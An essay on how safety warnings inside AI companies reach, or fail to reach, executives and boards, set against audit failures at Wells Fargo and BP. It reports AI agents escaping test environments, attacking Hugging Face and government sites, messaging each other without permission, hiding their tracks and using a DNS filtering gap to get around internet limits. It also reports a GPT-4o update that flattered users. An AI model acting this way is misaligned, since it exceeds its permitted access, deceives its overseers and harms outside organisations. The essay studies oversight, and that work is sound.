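In one suggestive example from spring 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, its standard model at the time, and the new version agreed enthusiastically with almost anything users told it. *Rolling Stone* reported that this could interact dangerously with mental illness, and OpenAI withdrew the update. Days before the withdrawal, an employee had boasted online that it was the quickest update yet to the main 4o line. The fault may have been unrelated to the speed, since more days of the same tests might also have missed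 it. But the employee's pride suggests that people at the company valued speed.

According to Obsolete, Google DeepMind released its flagship model in 2025 without a safety report, published one weeks later, and gave few details in the first version. Its staff may have done all the tests on time, but a late report is still a problem for customers and outside researchers, who have to use the model for weeks without knowing what the company found. Obsolete treats the episode as part of a general pattern of cutting corners but does not report a reason from the company, so the link to competition is a guess.

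### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped some research that could run code or reach the internet. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause training, as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

OpenAI's own tests then showed big improvements in hacking skills in Astra, an upcoming model that had not yet caused an accident. Based on those results and expert opinion, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, and it told the public the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's framework requires adequate safeguards during the development of a critical model, not just before its release.

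On 18 August, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. The company's largest planned training run was still on hold. Much of the work on Astra was also on hold until staff could move it to more secure systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

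OpenAI reported significant expense and delays to its research, and estimated that better monitoring would add 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. It also moved resources into safety, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). At least one competitor, Meta, was speeding up at the time, judging by the headline of PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. Altman said that the whole field would have to agree on safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime", according to The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*.

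The Astra decision is the best evidence so far that a frontier AI company will act on an internal warning when doing so is expensive. The warning came from a safety evaluation, not from internal audit. Executives plainly knew about it, but the directors' role is unclear. Altman explained the pause publicly, and neither The Tribune nor ARY News, in *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026), describes a decision by the board or its Safety and Security Committee.

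OpenAI was also under unusual pressure. It had just had an embarrassing accident, and a week before the announcement Senator Bernie Sanders had called on AI companies to stop development, according to The Insider's *OpenAI объявила о замедлении разработки ИИ после сбоя в контроле над агентами*. If Astra had attacked another company a month after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI could have expected lawsuits and angry regulators. In terms of the earlier decision rule, the breach had raised the share of the harm that OpenAI could expect to bear, so even a board that cared only about money might have approved this pause.

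The second pause followed a smaller incident on 20 September. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that an agent in training was trying to identify the author of a blog post. It was not supposed to have access to the live internet. When its searches failed, it found a gap in the filtering of the Domain Name System, which computers use to look up internet addresses, and used the gap to send questions to an outside chatbot. After the chatbot answered that the capital of France is Paris, the agent sent 18 more questions.

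After this incident, OpenAI paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, because its safety case had relied on the assumptions that a model could not reach the internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. It also gave up on training the model involved. The incident did almost no direct harm and the response was expensive, so this is better evidence of caution than the August pause. But it was also a second escape within about two months, and carrying on as normal would have been hard to explain to the public.

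OpenAI's executives had already tried to fix part of the problem in August, when they told teams to pause an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a serious security alert was false. In September the training run failed to stop automatically, staff were unsure whether it should have stopped, and someone ended it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert. If the August rule covered this alert, as it seems to have, it failed the first time it was needed, and the company took about five times as long as the rule allowed.

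OpenAI restarted training on 1 October, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. It had used AI agents to look for weaknesses in the few services that still connected its training systems to the outside, and they found some in almost every one, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Besides closing the gap, OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. It has not said exactly what would persuade it to reconnect them.

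The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total, nearly a quarter of the usual 110 days between major releases. This is only a rough guide to how much the pauses set OpenAI back, because some work continued during them and some work on Astra stopped for longer. OpenAI could also keep selling its existing models. The pauses show that it will give up several weeks of training after a failure, but not that it would let a competitor take the lead for a year.

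### Slowing down only if others do

In late July, employees of several frontier AI companies published a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that every company was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down by itself, and asked the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of AI development. By the time of thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 1,224 people had signed. On the evening of 28 July they included 350 from OpenAI, about 3.3% of its workforce, and 546 from Anthropic, about 9.8%. (The workforce figures come from LinkedIn, so the percentages are approximate.)

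The petition had management's support at Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it. Both companies endorsed it, and Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the wording. Yet nearly a quarter of the 1,134 signatories on a list saved in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) withheld their names, so some employees may still have thought that signing was risky.

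The petition also placed very little burden on the companies. The signatories asked for tools to slow development later, if necessary, and did not ask their employers to slow down now. The petition is good evidence that many people in these companies believe competition affects their decisions. It is weaker evidence about whether the companies would accept a slower pace once the tools existed.

Amodei went further on 12 September, arguing that the industry must improve its models more slowly. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if companies used the time to make their models safer. He feared that within six to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026).

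He did not propose to stop training. As Singh (2026) explains in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*, his plan has three steps:

- Each frontier AI company gives outside evaluators access similar to an employee's.
- Companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety. The US government might have to exempt them from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors.
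- Governments extend the coordination to the rest of the world, including authoritarian countries, possibly with a "speed limit" on how fast AI can improve itself.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, which does not directly slow anything down. The other two steps depend on competitors and governments. This is consistent with the policy Anthropic had adopted in February and with Amodei's view, reported by Financial Express in *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026), that competition makes the risks worse.

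Altman agreed with him about the pace. According to The Business Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), Altman had already told OpenAI's staff that the company might slow down, perhaps together with other companies, and that some of them might refuse. Pachocki wanted voluntary slowdowns to become common until the industry had shared safety standards. Neither these remarks nor Amodei's essay was a board decision.

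A general slowdown may also suit the companies already in front, because it would make them harder to overtake, but that does not make the safety argument wrong. The two motives, safety and protecting a lead, would produce different behaviour if the US government granted the antitrust exemption. Companies that sincerely wanted to slow down would then have to agree on how much, let outsiders verify it, and accept limits on their own most profitable models.

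## What happened to safety warnings raised inside AI companies

OpenAI paused its training only after its agents had broken out. Companies find it harder to change course when the only sign of trouble is an employee's concern. Most of the publicly known warnings were raised at OpenAI, but this doesn't mean that OpenAI ignores its staff more than its competitors do. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and now runs a competitor, xAI, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman, and the trial in spring 2026 brought out years of OpenAI's memos and private messages but far less about xAI.

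None of the warnings came from internal auditors. They came from employees and executives, and in one case from a director.

### Two models and a review panel

OpenAI and Microsoft, an early investor, had a joint panel called the Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to review models before release. Despite its name, it was not a board of directors.

Microsoft released an early version of ChatGPT in India without completing a required safety review, according to a *New Yorker* article quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*. Altman briefed OpenAI's directors for many hours without mentioning it. One director, Tasha McCauley, found out when an employee took her aside after a meeting and asked if she knew about "the breach". Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, recalled that it was "kind of completely ignored".

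The directors therefore learned an important piece of safety information through a chance conversation. Altman may have considered the release Microsoft's mistake, but the board still needed to know that a model could reach the public without the panel's approval. The release was one of the red flags that led the directors to dismiss Altman in 2023, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

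The panel came up again when Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified. She said Altman had told her that the legal department had cleared a new GPT model to skip the panel. She checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its top lawyer, and his account did not match Altman's. To be safe, she made sure the panel reviewed the model (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*).

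Musk's lawyer contended Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review, according to Piedmont Exedra. If this was the same model Murati testified about, her testimony contradicts the lawyer on the main point. David Schizer, a governance expert whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour, testified that a board can't accept a skipped review even if the model turns out to be safe. He was assuming Musk's version of events was true, but the principle seems right. If a board excuses every skipped review that does no harm, it will find out which review mattered only after an accident.

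Murati's check appears to have worked, but she was senior enough to question the company's lawyer and already doubted what Altman told her. A junior engineer who heard that the lawyers had approved a launch would probably have gone ahead.

### The board crisis of November 2023

In autumn 2023 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of its six directors, told other directors that he doubted Altman should run the company. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, either Adam D'Angelo or all three independent directors (D'Angelo, McCauley and the AI policy expert Helen Toner) asked Sutskever to collect screenshots as evidence.

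*Sam Altman May Control Our Future* (Farrow and Marantz, 2026) reports that Sutskever and some colleagues compiled about seventy pages of workplace messages and personnel documents. They photographed some of the material with a phone, apparently to avoid detection on company devices. Sutskever sent the final memos as disappearing messages, alleging that Altman had misrepresented facts to executives and directors and deceived them about safety procedures. Many of the incidents were minor individually, and the case against Altman rested on their number.

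This was a poor way for a board to get information. Internal auditors of the kind Schuett proposes would have had a right to see the documents and would have kept a copy of their findings.

The directors dismissed Altman on 17 November, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Toner later testified that the cause was a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, rather than any single event (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*). McCauley testified that the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what he told them.

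Hundreds of employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Sutskever signed a letter supporting Altman's return, and testified that he did so to keep the company from being destroyed. Murati had supplied material for the memos and had become interim chief executive, but she too criticised the board's decision and testified that OpenAI had been at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". Altman returned in less than five days, and Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their board seats.

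OpenAI's directors acted on an internal warning at great risk to the business, but could not make their decision last. They also badly misjudged the consequences. According to OpenAI, the law firm WilmerHale, which investigated the affair, found that the directors had not expected to destabilise the company.

The crisis is less clear evidence of how a board would treat an audit finding. The memos were about a person rather than a fault in a model. WilmerHale found that the decision to fire Altman did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, or about the pace of development. This is consistent with the claim that the India release counted against him, if the directors were troubled that he hadn't told them about it. They also ran a nonprofit and had a duty to put humanity's safety above the company's success, or even its survival. Directors who answer to shareholders might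 not have fired him.

### What the later directors could read

The departing directors asked for an investigation and a new board independent enough to oversee it. According to Farrow and Marantz, Altman texted Microsoft's Satya Nadella to propose a board of D'Angelo, former Harvard president Lawrence Summers and technology executive Bret Taylor, with Taylor handling the investigation. All three served on the new board. McCauley had worried that Taylor would be too deferential to Altman.

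WilmerHale concluded that the old board had broad discretion to dismiss Altman but that his conduct "did not mandate removal" (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI published a summary but no full report, and the new directors were supposed to hear the findings in oral briefings. Altman said he believed that everyone who joined the board after his return had received the briefings. A person with direct knowledge told the *New Yorker* that this was a lie. Either way, a director who joined years later would struggle to check findings that were delivered orally.

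Board minutes can be disputed. When OpenAI created its first for-profit company, the director Holden Karnofsky objected that the deal undervalued the nonprofit. According to notes from the time, he voted against it, but the minutes record an abstention. A lawyer for the board had warned that a vote against the deal might give someone reason to investigate the new structure. OpenAI says several employees recall Karnofsky abstaining. His objection was about money, not safety, but the dispute matters here because defenders of internal audit expect minutes to make directors more careful about refusing a recommendation.

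The trial did not settle whether Altman had misled the board. According to KTVU's *Live updates*, the judge accepted an advisory jury's verdict for OpenAI and dismissed Musk's claims because he had sued too late. Altman testified that he was honest and trustworthy. When Musk's lawyer asked him about the former directors' accusations, he mostly said he was not aware of them or asked to see the specific testimony, as Gold and Delouya (2026) report in *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI*.

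### Promises that managers made and did not keep

Managers sometimes agree to a safety request and then fail to carry it out. According to the *New Yorker* article, this happened to Dario Amodei at OpenAI. Before a deal with Microsoft, he gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands. The first was to preserve OpenAI's promise that, if another developer came close to building human-level AI safely, OpenAI would stop competing with it and help it instead.

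Altman agreed. As the deal was closing, Amodei found a new provision that let Microsoft block any merger, which would have made the promise very hard to keep. When he confronted Altman, Altman denied that the provision existed, and Amodei read it aloud. Altman doesn't remember this. Amodei and several colleagues left in 2020 to found Anthropic.

In 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems more capable than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Four people who worked on the team or closely with it said it got between 1% and 2%. Jan Leike, who led the team with Sutskever, complained to Murati. She told him to stop pressing, saying the commitment had never been realistic. The researchers believed OpenAI kept the better hardware for profitable work, which OpenAI disputes.

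Leike resigned in May 2024 and wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and OpenAI disbanded his team. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike that the company would delay releases if it had not reached its safety bar, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024).

Soon afterwards OpenAI created the Safety and Security Committee, which had 90 days to review the company's safeguards and report to the full board. Three directors joined it, but IT Brew's *OpenAI’s new safety board is mostly OpenAI executives* (2024) pointed out that Altman and several executives responsible for the work under review did too. Leike's resignation may have had more effect than his complaint to Murati, but the first result was a committee on which managers reviewed their own work.

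An auditor could have settled the dispute over computing power quickly by comparing the usage logs with the amount promised. Amodei's case was harder to check because it required reading a contract closely enough to see that one clause undid another. In both cases, the person who wanted the safeguard had to find out for themselves that it was missing.

### Testers' doubts about GPT-4o and Bard

In April 2025 some people testing an update to GPT-4o told OpenAI that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because the automated tests had gone well and users in a limited trial liked it. The company withdrew it within days because the model agreed with users too readily.

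In a May 2025 account of the previous month's GPT-4o update, OpenAI admitted that it had not tested specifically for flattery before release and that launching the update had been the wrong call. It promised to let testers' doubts block future launches even when quantitative test results were good, but the account did not mention the company's directors.

The testers' warning was easy to override because "slightly off" didn't indicate how serious the fault was or how long to delay, while the case for launching rested on scores that could be charted. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this kind of neglect when employers reward only what they can measure. An auditor who had asked before the launch which test would detect a model that flatters people would have learned that there was none, and could properly have reported that as a finding.

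In March 2023, two Google employees who reviewed the company's AI products tried to stop the launch of Bard, the chatbot whose public mistakes hurt Alphabet's share price. They thought it made inaccurate and dangerous statements, the *New York Times* reported the following month. According to the newspaper's sources, the head of their group changed their document to remove the recommendation against launching and play down the risks. She said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added risks to the document. Google launched Bard in March and called it an experiment.

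If the newspaper's sources are right, a manager softened a written recommendation before it could reach people with more authority. Nobody has reported that Alphabet's directors saw either version.

### The e-mails before the Hugging Face breach

Two OpenAI employees e-mailed top executives in 2026 to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to go as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time. According to the employees, the executives introduced no new security measures. The *New York Times*, which saw the messages, reported this in September, and DT Next republished the article as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*.

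Months after the e-mails, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments and attacked Hugging Face and other organisations. The agents also communicated with each other without permission and tried to cover their tracks, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). By late September, about a dozen cases were known, including breaches or attempted breaches of US government websites. Nobody had told the models to do any of this. OpenAI has been reviewing what its agents did and notifying affected organisations, and it let METR examine internal records of the Hugging Face breach.

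This warning matches a later accident more closely than any other public warning at an AI company. The employees had named the activity that went wrong, and the executives cited the release schedule as their reason for not changing it. In terms of the earlier decision rule, they treated a delay as worse than a risk they had not measured.

The e-mails may look more decisive in hindsight than they were. Executives at a large company get many warnings, and journalists tend to find the ones that came true. The *Times* does not establish that the monitoring the employees wanted would have stopped the agents, and it is suing OpenAI over copyright. However, its reporters read the messages, and two other employees said that workers had raised concerns about testing for months and that executives had brushed them aside or acted too slowly.

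OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company took all security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He added that the company recognised it needed to move faster and had slowed some of its development.

The warning reached executives, but there is no public evidence that it went further. Employees said that Brockman and Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, made many of the daily security decisions and that Altman was not closely involved. The article does not mention the board. A chief audit executive who judged the risk too high would have had to report it to the directors, but the two employees had no such duty and possibly no safe way to do so.

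Outsiders who reported security flaws to OpenAI had some of the same trouble. Researchers at Hacktron, a security company, found one that could have let them read employees' internal messages. Stuckey called it "pretty sad" that they had gone to such lengths, though he later apologised and OpenAI paid them $6,500. The Objective-See Foundation, a nonprofit, reported a flaw that could expose a user's whole chat history on a compromised device. OpenAI fixed it only after one of the foundation's analysts contacted Stuckey and friends at the company directly. McCauley also learned about the India release through a personal contact, and a company that relies on such contacts will miss warnings from people who don't have them.

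Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models escaped from tests and attacked outside systems without the companies knowing. The *Times* article does not say whether anyone at those companies had warned about it.

### The letter from three dismissed researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had both worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face breach, Korbak as OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. Korbak had been warning for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. He believes the company dismissed him because of these warnings, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

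His warning concerned a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working on a problem. Staff or software can read this text and sometimes catch a model planning something it shouldn't. They lose this safeguard if the written reasoning stops reflecting what the model is doing, or if a new design lets the model reason without writing anything down.

On 8 October Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and another oversight body, the Mission Advisory Council. They urged OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside evaluators and not to use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR. They argued that frontier AI companies should not do anything that makes models harder to monitor as long as safety depends on monitoring. They also asked for clear rules about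 how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

The two sides disagree about why OpenAI dismissed them:

- Korbak says a manager told him that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, gave no details and put nothing in writing. He says talking to METR was his job.
- Balesni says OpenAI told him he had talked too much to outside safety organisations. He says he removed sensitive details before sharing anything and kept his managers informed.
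- Wang had permission to use an executive's e-mail account for recruiting. By her account, she asked the IT staff to remove the access when she no longer needed it, and they failed to. She later opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.
- OpenAI says an investigation found that all three had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that the breach of trust went beyond what they described in the letter. It says it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

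Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI treats employment matters as private and has not published its evidence. A company must be able to dismiss people who leak its secrets. But the researchers say that OpenAI was still writing its policies for the investigation while it was under way. If so, someone could have broken a rule in good faith, and both sides could be sincere.

OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day that they were finalising contracts with outside assessors, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. TRT Haber reported that a spokesperson told the *Wall Street Journal* the company fully agreed with the letter's recommendations. But the research leaders agreed to less on monitoring than the researchers had asked for. They wrote that keeping models monitorable "requires an industry-wide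 commitment, including from OpenAI", but did not say that OpenAI would hold back a less monitorable design if its competitors went ahead with theirs.

The letter matters because it was addressed to a committee of the board. Before his dismissal, Balesni had also been discussing cross-company commitments on monitoring with directors and executives, so some directors probably already knew of the concern. Research managers replied publicly, but neither Financial Express nor CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* mentions a reply from the committee. OpenAI did sign agreements with evaluators in November.

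Wang warned her former colleagues that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next", as quoted in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. An employee who believes her will hesitate to send the kind of e-mail about monitoring that the two employees sent.

### Two resignations

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and warned that AI could cause human extinction. He thought neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. KJZZ reported that the Hugging Face breach contributed to his decision to resign. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, left by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI responded that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

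These resignations are weak evidence about boards. Coxon and Robinson were judging whole companies, and a board can't respond to "the culture is broken" the way it could to a report of an untested filter. It would help to know whether either of them first reported a specific failing inside the company, and who responded.

Public warnings can influence executives. Coxon's resignation drew lawmakers' attention, and on 12 September Altman responded to that summer's safety concerns by promising outside evaluators more access. Anthropic had just made a similar promise, so he may also have been keeping up with a competitor.

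### Warnings that changed a decision

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had raised security concerns. This is the clearest public case of employees stopping a launch at a frontier AI company. OpenAI had revealed a second escape about a week earlier, which gave executives strong reason to listen. The company gave up whatever the finished model would have earned. The *Times* does not report which executives heard the concerns or whether the directors took part in the decision.

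The Safety and Security Committee twice formally asked to delay a model. These requests are better evidence about a board because directors made them and management did not resist. The public might never have heard of them, or of Murati's check on the review panel, without Musk's lawsuit.

In OpenAI's early years, its executives discussed a plan to make governments compete to fund the company, so that no country could safely refuse. Several employees talked about quitting, and the executives dropped the plan. Page Hedley, who worked there at the time, thought Altman cared more about losing staff than about the danger of causing a war. Brockman says he was never serious about the idea.

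Employees' threats to leave worked then, and they worked again in November 2023, when they brought Altman back. Researchers who can build frontier AI are scarce, so losing many of them at once could hurt a company more than a delayed launch. This gives staff a lot of power when most of them agree, but it did not help two people who were worried about monitoring.

Most warnings that a company acts on probably stay private. Announcing a delay could embarrass the company and alert attackers to a weakness, and the employee who gave the warning has no grievance to take to a journalist. Nobody can tell from the known cases how often companies act on warnings.

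### How far the warnings got

The table covers the warnings that a company ignored, reversed or has not clearly resolved.

| Warning | Highest known recipient | What happened | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's safety demands | OpenAI's chief executive | He agreed, but the deal undercut the main demand | Remedy not carried out |
| India release without review | A director, by chance | Altman left it out of his briefings; it later counted against him | On the way up |
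| Reviewers' objection to Bard | Head of the review group | She reportedly removed the recommendation | On the way up |
| Leike's complaint about computing power | OpenAI's chief technology officer | She told him to stop pressing | Remedy not carried out |
| Sutskever's memos | Independent directors | They dismissed Altman, who returned within five days | Remedy reversed |
| Testers' unease about GPT-4o | Whoever approved the launch | OpenAI released the update, then withdrew it | Below the board |
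| E-mails about monitoring | OpenAI's top executives | Testing continued without new safeguards | Below the board |
| Letter from the dismissed researchers | Safety and Security Committee | OpenAI agreed in public; the committee's response is unknown | Unclear |

In five of the eight cases, the warning reached executives or more junior managers but is not known to have reached the board. None of the eight clearly shows a board ignoring a warning it received about a model. The India release comes closest, because nobody has explained what the directors did between learning of it and dismissing Altman. The letter could become the first clear case if the committee does nothing about monitoring.

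"Suppression" is too strong a word for some of the warnings that did not reach the board. Nobody has shown that executives hid the e-mails about monitoring from the directors. The executives may have thought the decision was theirs, and under OpenAI's rules the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision on releases. If no rule specifies which disagreements must go to the board, an executive can fail to report one without meaning to conceal it.

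These cases support Schuett's view that directors depend too much on what executives choose to tell them. They are much less useful for testing the pessimists' claim that informed directors would put the business first. Employees who leak can show a journalist their own e-mails and the answers they received, but they rarely know what the directors later read or decided. If a board received a finding and quietly accepted the risk, the evidence would be in private minutes, and only the directors and the few others in the room could reveal it.

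## What boards in other industries did with audit findings

After a bank fails or an aeroplane crashes, investigators and courts can demand board papers of the kind that AI companies keep private. Banks, oil companies and manufacturers have employed internal auditors for decades. Their records show where audit findings were held up and, occasionally, what directors did after reading one.

### How often auditors come under pressure

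Larry Rittenberg of the University of Wisconsin and Patricia Miller of Deloitte surveyed North American chief audit executives (494 of them, according to Journal of Accountancy) for the research foundation of the Institute of Internal Auditors. Nearly 55% said they had been told at least once to omit or modify an important finding, according to the Wisconsin School of Business' *Internal Auditors Face Intense Political Pressures to Influence Findings* (2015). 49% said they had been told not to audit a high-risk area, and nearly 32% said they had been ordered to work in a low-risk area so that an executive could investigate or retaliate against another person.

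The researchers also held 23 interviews. Miller describes a chief executive who, on legal advice, refused to meet the head of audit to avoid direct knowledge of a problem. Another executive gave the board their own version of events before the auditor could present the results. One head of audit ignored an executive, went to the board, and was no longer welcome at key executive meetings.

The IIA's global survey of the same year asked auditors of every rank whether anyone had directed them to suppress or significantly modify a *valid* finding or report. Rittenberg's *Ethics and Pressure* reports that 23% of about 10,000 respondents said yes and 11% preferred not to answer. Among chief audit executives, 29% said yes. The word "valid" may explain part of the gap between that figure and the 55% in the North American survey, since it excludes cases where the manager was right and the auditor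 wrong. Rittenberg accepts that some pressure is honest disagreement about the facts. The North American survey was also smaller, and auditors who had been pressured may have been more willing to answer it.

Respondents who had felt pressure could name more than one source.

| Source of pressure | Named by audit chiefs | Named by audit staff |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | 38% | 15% |
| Operations management | 25% | 21% |
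| Chief financial officer | 24% | 11% |
| Board of directors | 12% | 7% |
| Audit committee | 6% | 5% |
| Internal audit department itself | 9% | 44% |

Most of the pressure on audit chiefs comes from executives, as Schuett's account of part-time directors would predict. But some comes from board members, and an auditor who escalates a finding to them is appealing to the people who want it changed. The 44% in the last row is also worrying, because it suggests that findings are often toned down before they leave the audit team. Rittenberg offers a more innocent explanation, that inexperienced staff raise trivial points and their bosses cut them.

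Punishment for standing firm was usually mild. A third of those who answered reported being excluded from meetings, and only about 1% reported a pay cut. But exclusion is a serious loss for an auditor, because meetings are where people discuss the problems. About half of audit chiefs said management, not the board or its audit committee, had the final say on their performance review. Pressure was also more common in small departments, where 27% of auditors in teams of up to nine people reported it, compared with 20% in departments of 50 to 299. A team that OpenAI is building from scratch will probably start small, where pressure was more common.

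These figures are more than ten years old, and newer surveys used different questions. At an IIA conference in Australia, 14% of the auditors surveyed said they had suffered sanctions for an unfavourable report, and 45% said they had made findings that nobody acted on in time. *Internal auditors 'bullied into silence'* (King, 2022) does not give the number of respondents, and people at a conference may not be typical. It also quotes the head of the Australian institute, who said that Commonwealth Bank's audit committee ignored red flags raised by internal auditors and did not pass them to the full board. OpenAI's audit committee could likewise fail to pass a finding about an AI safeguard to its full board.

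Cutting budgets is another way to weaken auditors. In North America, the share of internal audit departments reporting a budget cut rose from 11% to 19% between 2024 and 2025, according to the Internal Audit Foundation's *Internal audit is being asked to do more with less* (2026). CFO Brew's *Internal auditors had a rough 2025* (2026) reports that 45% of 373 audit chiefs thought their funding mostly or completely sufficient, down from 53% a year earlier. Many of these cuts were probably ordinary cost-saving, but a department with fewer people will find fewer problems whatever the motive.

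### How many recommendations get carried out

Companies rarely publish what became of their auditors' recommendations. The best long-running data on this comes from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. By fiscal 2025, agencies had carried out 77% of the recommendations GAO had made five years earlier, against a target of 80%, according to its *Performance and Accountability Report 2025* (2026).

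GAO used to measure the share of its recommendations that had been implemented after four years, which fell from 77% in 2020 to 70% in 2024. It then extended the period to five years, explaining that problems had become more complex and often involved several agencies. The extra year may account for much of the apparent recovery from 70% to 77%.

Agencies' implementation rates differ widely. The Department of Agriculture reached 82%, according to GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), and the Defense Department 67%, according to Legis1. NASA's rate was 72%. An agency with a respectable overall rate can still leave open the recommendations that GAO considers most important, which GAO raises in letters to agency heads. GAO flagged three of these to NASA in August 2025, and ExecutiveGov's *GAO Cites NASA Inaction on 2025 Priority Recommendations* (2026) reports that NASA had completed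 none of them a year later.

A company might do better or worse than a government agency. Its board can order a change and pay for it the same week, while an agency may have to wait for Congress. But an agency doesn't have to worry about a competitor's launch, and GAO publishes most of its reports, checks progress at least once a year and can testify to the people who set the agency's budget. A company's internal auditors can't apply this kind of public pressure. The 77% also counts easy and expensive recommendations equally, so it doesn't show how often agencies accept the expensive ones. Five years is also long enough for an AI company to release about 16 major models.

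### Wells Fargo and its sales targets

An internal investigator at the American bank Wells Fargo wrote a memo in 2004 about employees who cheated to meet sales targets, some by opening accounts that customers had not asked for. Cases had risen from 63 in 2000 to a projected 680 in 2004, and the investigator recommended that the bank consider reducing or dropping the targets. The memo went to the chief auditor, among others, according to the *Sales Practices Investigation Report* that the bank's independent directors published in 2017.

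Wells Fargo kept the sales targets for another 12 years. Its branches earned a large share of its profits, and the bank regularly told investors how many products the average customer held. It blamed individual employees for the cheating and dismissed about 5,300 of them between 2011 and early 2016.

Internal audit examined the controls for catching employees who cheated and generally found that they worked, but it did not try to find out why so many were cheating. Similarly, an AI company's auditors could confirm that staff investigate every safety alert without asking why there are so many.

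Sales practices began to appear in risk reports to Wells Fargo's directors in 2014. In May 2015 managers told the board's risk committee of about 230 dismissals. The directors learned of the 5,300 dismissals only in September 2016, when the bank agreed to pay $185 million to regulators and the city of Los Angeles. Managers had, at least in effect, suppressed the scale of the problem, since the board had the topic on its agenda but badly wrong numbers. Even so, a newspaper had described the problem in 2013, and the directors could have pressed harder.

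Wells Fargo paid $3 billion in 2020 to settle federal investigations into its sales practices, and the Federal Reserve limited its growth for more than seven years. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a bank regulator, also penalized two of the bank's auditors, who had contested the charges. In January 2025 it ordered the former chief auditor, David Julian, to pay $7 million and a senior colleague, Paul McLinko, to pay $1.5 million for failing to audit the sales practices properly and failing to escalate the problem. Breaking the professional rule on escalating accepted risks carries no such penalty, so a bank's audit chief has a reason to speak up that an AI company's audit chief lacks.

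### BP's Texas City refinery

On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. Workers restarting a unit had overfilled a tower, and fuel escaped through an old vent stack. A flare, which burns off escaping fuel safely, would have been a much better design, but neither BP nor the refinery's previous owner had installed one there.

The US Chemical Safety Board found in its 2007 investigation report that BP had received many written warnings about its Texas City refinery. A 2002 study described the refinery's equipment as in decline. BP's internal audit group in London reviewed 35 business units, including Texas City, and reported in 2004 that people widely tolerated breaches of basic safety rules. In January 2005, consultants who had surveyed the refinery's workers found that they were exceptionally afraid of a catastrophe.

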